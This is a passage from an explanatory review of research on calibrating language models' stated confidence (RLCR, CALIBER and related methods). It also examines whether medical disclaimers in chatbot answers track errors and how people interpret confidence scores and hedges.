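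| Second model trained to predict that model's errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated figure after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the new question sets, the error was about half that of the untrained model, but at 21 points it was still large.

The answer's token probability ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, although the probabilities were far too high. RLCR might therefore add little for someone who only wants to rank answers to familiar questions. RLCR ranked answers best on the new datasets.

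The results depended on the training questions. After RLCR on mathematics, the AUROC on new subjects was 0.60 and the ECE 0.25. Training first on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 improved these to 0.66 and 0.18, but accuracy on the new subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. When several runs of a trained model gave incompatible answers to a question on a new subject, their confidence scores often added up to more than 100%.

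### Several answers with a confidence each

One way to deal with incompatible answers is to have the model list them together. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR so that a model reasons once and then gives $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the right answers and subtracts the average squared penalty:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - y_i)^2.$$

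In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to give three answers in one response. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct at once, each set of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 from three separate runs of a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The set also took 510 tokens instead of 1,378. However, the first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% under ordinary RLCR. Confidence in the first diagnosis was almost perfectly calibrated with either method.

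The figures don't always follow the reasoning. In one trace, the model ranks tuberculosis first, pneumonia second and bronchitis third, then gives them 40%, 30% and 30%, which loses the ranking of pneumonia above bronchitis. The three figures also add up to 100%, although they don't have to when several diagnoses can be correct.

This tendency did more harm on a hard version of HotpotQA with one correct answer per question. The model's three answers included the correct one in fewer than 30% of cases, so its three confidence figures should usually have added up to much less than 100%. Puri and colleagues found that the model still strongly tended to make them add up to 100%, even after training. The ECE of the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR.

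### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER*, from the AI company Cohere's research lab, has a model state its confidence twice, once after reading the question and again after answering it. The two figures estimate different probabilities. With $x$ for the question, $c$ for the reasoning trace and $a$ for the answer, they are

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(y=1 \mid x, c, a).$$

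Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 of 32 attempts. Its chance of success before it reasons is 20/32, or 62.5%, so that is the training target for the early confidence figure in all 32 attempts. The target for the later figure, given after the model has produced an answer, is 1 in the 20 correct attempts and 0 in the other 12. If nothing in the trace distinguishes correct attempts from incorrect ones, the best later figure is still 62.5%. If a trace reaches a contradiction, the later figure should fall.

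The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematical problems and compared their method with simplified versions of other methods, including RLCR. They also swapped the two targets. The table gives the results for the larger model, with ECE calculated from the later figure.

| 30-billion-parameter model | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
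| ECE, *CALIBER* | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| ECE, *CALIBER* with targets swapped | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.256 | 0.536 |
| Accuracy, *CALIBER* | 81.7% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 4.9% |
| Average early confidence when wrong | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Average later confidence when wrong | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Matching the target to the moment clearly helped on all three new subjects, where both models had a lower ECE than with swapped targets. RLCR also reduced the larger model's accuracy on GPQA to 42.8%, compared with 59.9% after training on right answers only. *CALIBER* avoided most of that loss.

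The larger model's early figure was almost useless. It averaged 0.88 on SimpleQA for both right and wrong answers, although the model got only one question in twenty right. The smaller model's early figure varied with the subject, falling from 0.63 for wrong answers in mathematics to 0.37 for wrong answers on SimpleQA. *CALIBER* suggests that the method works on new subjects because the model first estimates how solvable the question is. The larger model's results don't fit that explanation, since its later figure improved while its early figure barely changed.

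### Training on the spread of sampled answers

A model can also learn to predict how much its own answers vary. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each training question and measured how far apart they were in meaning, in the same spirit as semantic entropy. A separate program turns each answer into a vector, and a matrix records how similar each pair of vectors is. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of this matrix, scaled to add up to 1, the spread is

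$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the spread is zero. If they fall into two unrelated groups of equal size, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the spread is 0.69.

The researchers used answers marked right or wrong to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this spread into a probability of error. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a question and a finished answer, reason about its uncertainty, and state that probability. The reward fell in proportion to how far the stated probability was from the target.

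| Training target | ECE, general knowledge | AUROC | ECE, school mathematics | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Calibrated spread of answers | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The model was trained only on general knowledge, so school mathematics was not part of that training. On mathematics questions, training on right and wrong answers left the model worse calibrated than no training, while training on the spread made it very well calibrated. The two methods ranked answers almost equally well.

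After training, the user gets an estimate of the spread without rerunning the model. But if the model makes the same mistake on every run, the spread is zero, so Jenane and colleagues' method trains the model to be confident in that mistake.

### Marking doubt inside the reasoning

A single confidence score at the end of an answer can't show which step caused the doubt. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of score with a marker, `<uncertain>`, that the model writes in its reasoning when a step seems unreliable. They trained separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the two methods on factual questions.

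The reward for the final score was algebraically the same as in RLCR. Training hardly changed accuracy (34.5% before, 35.8% after), but average confidence fell from 87% to 40%. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, although in a breakdown by question set it was still 0.211 on TriviaQA. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, though another 31% still had a confidence of roughly 50% to 70%.

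For the marker, a right answer earned 5 points without it and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and lost 2 points without it. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, writing the marker pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.57.$$

A model that followed this reward perfectly would omit the marker whenever its answer was at least 57% likely to be right, so a missing marker was never meant to indicate near certainty.

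Across six question sets, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, partly because the trained model almost always ended with a clear answer line and the original often did not. The trained model wrote a marker in 82% of its wrong answers, up from 46% for the original. The table shows the results for the five sets reported separately, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Question set | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a marker | Accuracy of answers without a marker |
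|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.0% | 72% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 40.8% | 67% | 55% |
| HotpotQA | 27.8% | 82% | 55% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.6% | 74% | 53% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 95% | 19% |

On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the model put a marker in 95% of its wrong answers, yet four out of five answers without a marker were wrong. The model got few questions right and marked most of its correct answers too, so the few unmarked errors still outnumbered the unmarked correct answers. A reader who took a missing marker to mean that an answer was right would do worst on the hardest questions. Guo and colleagues report that "silent" errors fell to 4.3% of wrong answers in another test, but that figure covers only errors they classed as confident.

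When the marker works, it shows the reader exactly what to look up. For example, when asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, the model named Alice Paul, wrote that it couldn't find her birthplace, and placed the marker there. But when asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, it answered golf instead of water polo and didn't use the marker. The answer was a single line, with no reasoning steps where the model could have expressed doubt.

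Guo and colleagues also used each signal to decide when to search for evidence before answering again. Using the final score produced a slightly higher share of exact answers than using the marker (41.6% against 40.9%) and required searches on fewer questions (48% against 61%). A final score is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to check an answer, while a marker is more useful for knowing what to check.

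### New subjects and harder questions

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) retested RLCR on three models trained on mathematics. The table shows averages over six sets of factual and reasoning questions outside mathematics.

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, right answers only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, right answers only | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
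| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved greatly, but ranking answers by confidence separated right from wrong hardly better than before any training. RLCR mainly prevented the harm that rewarding only correct answers would have done. On these subjects, the models seem to have become less confident overall without getting much better at identifying which answers were wrong.

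Harder questions cause a similar problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. However, Lee and Lee, using different training problems, found that the same model's ranking within mathematics improved after RLCR, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76.

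Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the figures that a model writes before this training begins. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If the model states the figure $q_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the pressure to state it more or less often is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for that figure and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all figures. A model that writes "30%" once in a thousand attempts gets almost no push towards it, even where 30% would be the best figure. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that stated confidence collapses to a handful of values in practice, and proposes reading the confidence from the model's output distribution instead.

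To address this, Wang and colleagues first teach the model to use a wider range of confidence figures. They run it 50 times on each question and assign each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result. If 60% of the runs succeed, correct responses get a target of 80% and incorrect ones get 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for every target, but learns to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tested.

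### Whether the figure reflects the reasoning or the question

A model can state well-calibrated confidence without examining its reasoning. Suppose it gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, and always states the matching percentage as its confidence. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.77, as good as many of the trained models. But it gives the same confidence to a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, so its stated confidence can't be used to detect an error in a particular reasoning trace.

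Several results suggest that trained models base their stated confidence largely on the question. Training on Jenane and colleagues' target, which depends only on the question, produced almost the same ranking as training on whether each answer was right. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training roughly halved the variation in confidence between attempts at the same question, from 0.121 to 0.062, while the correlation between a question's average confidence and its success rate rose from 0.31 to 0.56. Some of the lost variation may have been noise, but the confidence figures clearly came to follow the question more closely.

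Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration comes from its reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told their RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model rewarded only for correct answers left its ECE at 0.34. Both models still wrote out their ordinary reasoning, though, and could have based their stated confidence on it. In tests with separate classifiers, Damani and colleagues found that larger classifiers could judge confidence from the solution alone, while smaller ones benefited from a written analysis.

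There is some evidence that the reasoning contributes to the model's stated confidence. In *CALIBER*'s smaller model, confidence on mathematics rose by 5 points between the early and later figures when the answer was right, and fell by 8 points when it was wrong. The traces must have added some information that the model hadn't taken from the question. That information may still have been about how hard the question was, because the comparison doesn't match right and wrong attempts at the same question.

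One of the paper's examples looks more like a check of the reasoning. A person with flu starts two rounds of infection that leave 196 people infected, and the model has to find how many people each infected person infects per round. Its equation left out the people the first person infects in the second round, so it had no whole-number solution. The model tried 13 and 14, neither of which worked, and answered 14 instead of the correct 13, but it lowered its confidence from 80% to 30%.

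Lee and Lee try to encourage such checks by having the model state separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. The reward penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any difference between the two confidences when it is right. This improved calibration on new subjects, reducing Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.22 to 0.17, but the reward still depends on whether the final answer is right, not on whether the reasoning is. In the earlier shopping problem, where two wrong prices add up to the correct 8 dollars, the model would get the highest reward by stating 100% confidence in both its reasoning and its answer.

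## What disclaimers track and what they change

A confidence figure can at least vary from one answer to the next. A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" usually doesn't, and Bayes' rule shows what follows. Let $W$ stand for a wrong answer, $R$ for a right one, and $D$ for the presence of a notice. Once a reader has seen the notice, the chance that the answer is wrong is

$$P(W \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(D \mid W)\,P(W) + P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}.$$

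Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong and every answer carries a disclaimer. The disclaimer appears on right and wrong answers alike, so seeing it leaves the chance of error at 20%.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and adds a caveat to 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The caveat then appears on 120 wrong answers and 160 right ones, so an answer with it has a 43% chance of being wrong (120/280). An answer without it has an 11% chance (80/720). The caveat is informative because it is three times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. A notice added to every answer, or to a random half of them, would be uninformative. If a notice were more common on right answers, seeing it should make a reader less worried about an error.

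A disclaimer can also repeat what the reader already knows. Suppose a quarter of the questions are medical and the model gets 32% of those wrong, compared with 16% of the rest, which again makes 20% overall. If the disclaimer appears on every medical answer and nowhere else, the chance of error is 32% with it and 16% without it. But people know when they have asked a medical question, and the disclaimer doesn't help them identify which medical answers are wrong. How much a reader can learn from a disclaimer therefore depends on what triggers it.

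### What sets off a disclaimer

Most counts of disclaimers come from medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 500 common health questions, three times each, of models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models, with none from GPT-4.5 or Grok 3.

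The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline continued in later models. The researchers sent questions directly to the models, so the counts leave out any fixed notice that an app displays around the conversation. They report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the rest of the paper, because Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A plain average over the four 2025 models is about 10%.

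In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real questions from patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the person to consult a professional. Much of the gap between this figure and Sharma and colleagues' 0.97% must come from what the two studies counted. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out advice to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale, from no notice to urgent referral, and recorded the highest point each answer reached. Models seem to have mostly stopped writing "I am not a doctor", though they still advise people to see one.

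How often a model adds a disclaimer depends strongly on the topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies may pay more attention to emotionally sensitive subjects. Danger explains the gap poorly, since a wrong answer about mixing two medicines can be fatal.

Referrals, on the other hand, were stronger for more urgent complaints in all four models that Reis and colleagues studied. A doctor and a psychologist sorted the patients' questions into 77 of low urgency, 110 of intermediate and 40 of high. All but 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions at least advised seeing a professional, and only 15 of the 213 urgent referrals were for low-urgency complaints. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample was moderate to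 substantial.

An urgent referral doesn't necessarily express doubt. A model could be certain that crushing chest pain suggests a heart attack, and the referral would then be part of a correct answer. Reis and colleagues didn't check whether the medical advice was right, so their results can't show whether referrals were more common on wrong answers.

The prompt can affect how often a model adds a disclaimer as much as the medical complaint does. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* examined answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels. GPT-4o added a caution to 1.3% of its answers under one style of prompt and to around 70% under another. Results for the same model can also differ greatly between studies. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's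 answers about hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. Both studies counted statements about the model's own limits, so most of this gap probably comes from differences in the prompts, the images or the model version rather than in the definition.

Company policy presumably affects disclaimers, but the evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which design changes caused the decline they measured. Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, attribute a change in warnings to chatbot updates. Their foundation, which runs a homeopathy clinic, asked four chatbots for remedies in 100 cases and recorded 17 refusals. Sixteen of the refusals came on 17–18 June or 12–13 August 2025, and one chatbot gave 10 of the 17.

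This is weak evidence because the researchers seem to have entered the cases in order, so the clusters could reflect which complaints came up on those days. The best support for their explanation is a case of cough that one chatbot answered on 8 August and refused on 12 August. Even that could be chance, since the same question can get a different response on another run.

### Whether disclaimers mark harmful answers

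Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, tested whether disclaimers accompany bad advice. They wrote ten short descriptions of eye complaints in words a patient might use, and entered each one five times into both models. They judged every answer for potential harm and noted whether it contained a statement such as "I cannot give a diagnosis". The table shows five of the ten complaints.

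| Complaint | ChatGPT-4o, disclaimer | ChatGPT-4o, harmful | DeepSeek R1, disclaimer | DeepSeek R1, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stye | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Dry eye | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sudden double vision | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Corneal erosion | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Alkali burn | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

For nine of the ten complaints, DeepSeek R1 included the disclaimer in all five answers or in none, whether or not the answers were harmful. Something in the description of the complaint evidently triggered it. Urgency doesn't explain the pattern, because dry eye always got a disclaimer and an alkali burn, which needs immediate rinsing, never did.

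This regularity makes it possible to apply Bayes' rule to real answers. Of DeepSeek's 50 answers, 19 (38%) were potentially harmful. Knebel and colleagues' tables imply that 10 or 11 of the 29 answers with a disclaimer were potentially harmful (34% or 38%), as were 8 or 9 of the 21 without one (38% or 43%). The counts are given as ranges because one complaint had mixed results. A user who saw the disclaimer would have learned almost nothing about the risk.

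Across the ten complaints, the correlation between the share of answers with a disclaimer and the share that were harmful was about −0.07 for DeepSeek R1 and −0.51 for ChatGPT-4o. If the ChatGPT-4o correlation is real, its answers without a disclaimer are the more worrying ones. But with only ten complaints, a correlation that large can easily arise by chance. The researchers also judged harm themselves.

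In a newer study, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that disclaimers were less common on the harder of two tasks. In November 2025 they asked ten models, including ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 written questions about low back pain. Experts judged 88.4% of the recommendations accurate, and 82.8% of the answers had a disclaimer, which here included advice to consult a doctor. The models then interpreted scans in five deliberately difficult cases. They scored an average of 1.7 out of 4 on the three cases that depended on the images alone, and 28% of the answers to all five had a disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a disclaimer in all of its written answers and in none of its answers about the scans.

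Over the whole set, disclaimers were more common on the task the models did well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training relies mainly on text, so an image of a spine doesn't trigger a warning that the word "spine" would. They didn't test this, and the tasks differed in other ways. For example, some image prompts asked for a radiology report, which leaves less room for remarks to a patient. Gemini 3 Pro also showed the opposite pattern, with disclaimers on 36% of its written answers and on three of the five cases with scans.

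Among the models that Sharma and colleagues tested on medical images, those with lower diagnostic accuracy wrote more disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 between accuracy and disclaimers. Newer models tended to be both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers. Because the correlation compares different models, it doesn't help someone using a single model decide which of its answers to doubt.

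### What a fixed disclaimer does to its readers

A disclaimer that carries no information about an answer could still be useful if it prompts people to check. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants first answered two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test on their own. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had selected so that it was right about half the time, and answered again.

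One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it because "I may not have complete information about your context". A third group saw words with a low token probability highlighted, in pink below about 0.61 and in red below about 0.37. The last group saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it. The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

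| Advice shown | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a fixed disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice. It would be 1 if they followed both equally often. The disclaimer was the only change that raised the ratio significantly ($p = 0.04$).

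With the disclaimer, people rejected bad advice 12 points more often, a result at the edge of statistical significance. They also followed good advice 5 points more often, but that difference could easily be chance. With highlighting, people were clearly better at rejecting bad advice, but they followed good advice 14 points less often. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but it is large enough to matter if real.

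Highlighting looks slightly better than plain advice in the experiment only because half of the advice there was wrong. In ordinary use, most advice is right. If the advice were right in 90% of the cases where it differs from a person's own answer, then at the rates in the table, people would make the right choice about following it 64% of the time with plain advice, 70% with the disclaimer and 53% with highlighting.

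The disclaimer's benefit didn't carry over to the other task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues counted people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. By that measure, the disclaimer lowered the rate of following good advice from 80% to 74% and raised the rate of rejecting bad advice from 39% to 47%, but neither change was significant. People seem to have become a little more cautious about all advice. Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons across both tasks, and we would expect one or two results near $p = 0.05$ by chance. The favourable result on the reasoning questions therefore needs repeating.

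It is also unclear how the disclaimer helped, if it did. People who saw it spent about as long on the advice as people who saw no disclaimer, which is some evidence that they didn't check it more carefully. Unlike the other groups, they gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice.

### Disclaimers and the decision to see a doctor

Medical disclaimers usually have a more modest aim: to send people to a professional. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people ask simulated voice assistants, of the kind in use before chatbots like ChatGPT, about medicines. Each person heard four answers, two with a disclaimer that the information did not replace a doctor's advice. People said they would contact a professional after 19 of the 64 answers with the disclaimer (30%)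 and 4 of the 64 without it (6%).

All the advice in that experiment was harmful, so we can't tell from it whether the disclaimer would also have discouraged people from following good advice. Participants still said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 cases. They were more likely to say this if the assistant had repeated their question correctly, although that didn't make the advice any safer.

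A recent survey found no clear effect of disclaimers on whether people would seek a second opinion. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The answers varied in accuracy, tone and whether they had a disclaimer. Depending on the answer, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and between 41% and 88% when there wasn't. The 41% is doubtful, because the paper's other percentages for that answer add up to less than the remaining 59%.

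The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and its choice of answers makes the effect of disclaimers hard to isolate. The researchers judged ten answers right and five wrong. Six of the right answers had a disclaimer, but only one of the wrong ones did. So 1 of the 7 answers with a disclaimer was wrong, compared with 4 of the 8 without one, which is the reverse of what a warning should indicate.

The only wrong answer with a disclaimer was that heartburn is never dangerous, followed by a note that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Although 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, 77% thought the advice was inaccurate, which would be reason enough to seek one. A similar share wanted a second opinion after a wrong answer about a rash, even though that answer had no disclaimer.

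Accuracy had by far the clearest effect. Trust was about 2 points lower on a 7-point scale when answers were wrong. Tone seemed to matter little. On average, participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded at 5.4 for right answers in a confident tone and 5.3 for those in a tentative tone. For wrong answers, the averages were 4.0 and 4.1. People apparently judged how confident an answer sounded largely by whether they believed it.

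### Whether people stop noticing

People who use a chatbot every day may see the same notice thousands of times. Participants in these experiments saw one only a few times, so the results describe first impressions, and neither study followed people long enough to show whether the effect fades. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that repeatedly prove unfounded. Some of Bickmore and colleagues' participants predicted that they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time.

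Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that this has already happened, and that disclaimers can even increase trust by making an AI system seem honest. The evidence is weak. Fifty-two people read short passages about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three positions or no disclaimer. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average was 3.40 for bold text at the end, 3.26 for a banner at the top and 3.23 for small text at the end. It was 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so most of the rating can't reflect a disclaimer's influence. The differences between positions were not statistically significant.

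Todkar infers from the low rating for banners above the passages on AI (3.11) that people had grown used to disclaimers, but didn't measure how anyone's response changed with repetition. The idea that disclaimers increase trust rests on written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. Some of Bickmore and colleagues' participants made similar remarks, so a few people do react this way. Showing that disclaimers raise trust overall would require comparing trust in the same passages with and without a disclaimer, which Todkar doesn't report.

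Even without evidence on habituation, Bayes' rule gives a reason to be sparing with warnings. A person who ignores a notice that appears under every answer loses no information about which answers are wrong. But routine warnings that look the same as useful ones make the useful ones much less informative. If a cautious company takes the caveat that appears on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones and adds it at random to half of the remaining answers, it will appear on 80% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones. The chance of error when a reader sees the caveat then falls from 43% to 25%, while the chance of error without it stays at 11%.

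### The case for disclaimers

Disclaimers can give legal notice as well as track errors. A fixed statement under every answer may serve the legal purpose better than one that appears under only some answers. Reis and colleagues suggest that inconsistent disclaimers could expose developers and users to liability, though the law on harm from chatbots' medical advice is unsettled. One participant in a study by Bickmore and colleagues summed up the disclaimer as "Cover Yourself", and people who see it that way may not take it as a warning about their own case.

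Advice to see a professional more plausibly protects the user. Someone with sudden loss of vision needs an examination whether or not the chatbot has named the right cause. But GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 mostly told people to see a professional even when their complaints were suitable for self-care, and Reis and colleagues note that this could add to the load on health services.

A general notice can also correct a reader's belief about how reliable a model is. The calculations above assume that the reader knows 20% of answers are wrong. Someone who believes that a chatbot never makes mistakes would learn something important from "AI can make mistakes", but only the first time they read it, and they still wouldn't know how often the mistakes happen.

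Finally, an answer can be unsafe because of a fact the model never received, which no confidence score can reflect. In one of Bickmore and colleagues' scenarios, a person who takes a blood thinner asks what to take for a headache, and the assistant lists common painkillers including aspirin, which clinicians judged harmful for that person. If the person had forgotten to mention the blood thinner, the same list would be an ordinary answer to the question, and a model could give it with high token probabilities, high stated confidence and the same result on every run.

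Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. A statement that the model isn't a doctor would remind this person that the answer might be missing something, but wouldn't identify what. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that are specific to the symptom and include something the user can do. For the headache, the warning could be "Don't take these if you use a blood thinner; ask a pharmacist first", which tells the person what to check.

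## How people read confidence scores and hedges

A perfectly calibrated "85% confident" can still mislead someone who thinks it means the chatbot has already checked its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found this reading and several others when they interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, in March 2025. The interviewees looked at mock-ups of a chatbot that answered questions about a medicine's side effects and showed its confidence through a label, a percentage or its wording.

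The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence score measured. Suppose a ten-sentence answer comes with a confidence of 90%. Some interviewees would read this as the chance that the answer is right, and others as the share of it that is right, so that nine sentences are true and one is false. Still others thought of the score as how closely the answer follows its source, which may itself be wrong. One woman said that a very confident chatbot must have double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during their hour-long interview.

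Kumaran's experiments best support a reading different from all of these, which is that the model would still give its answer if it had the option to decline.

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

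### What a confidence label changes

In June 2025, the researchers showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. Most also saw an indicator: a label, a more prominent speech bubble, a percentage, source icons alone, or source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence. The researchers assigned high confidence (85% in the percentage version) and low confidence (30%) regardless of whether the answer was correct.

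On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference is statistically significant but small, about 4% of the scale's range. In the same groups, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Some of the wrong answers were dangerous, including one that gave a maximum daily dose of 7,400 mg instead of 2,400 mg.

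High confidence labels raised the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. If the effects of the label and of correctness add up, labeling every right answer high and every wrong answer low would have widened the gap in ratings only from about 0.15 to 0.30 points.

People then learned whether the answer was right, and again rated their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it. The differences between the kinds of indicator disappeared, which is unsurprising because a confidence label adds little for someone who has just seen the correct answer. However, trust fell more on average after a high-confidence label than after a low one (by 0.57 points against 0.41), though this may be partly because it started higher.

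Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err towards understating their confidence, because people judged confident mistakes especially harshly. This might protect trust in the chatbot, but it would also lead people to doubt correct answers.

The experiment may underestimate the effect of labels in ordinary use. People saw a single screenshot and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to study the label.

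### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

A model's probabilities can contain useful information that its readers never get. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They didn't see the model's own confidence. The researchers took this from the probability of the chosen option letter for multiple-choice questions, and from the true-or-false question described earlier for short answers.

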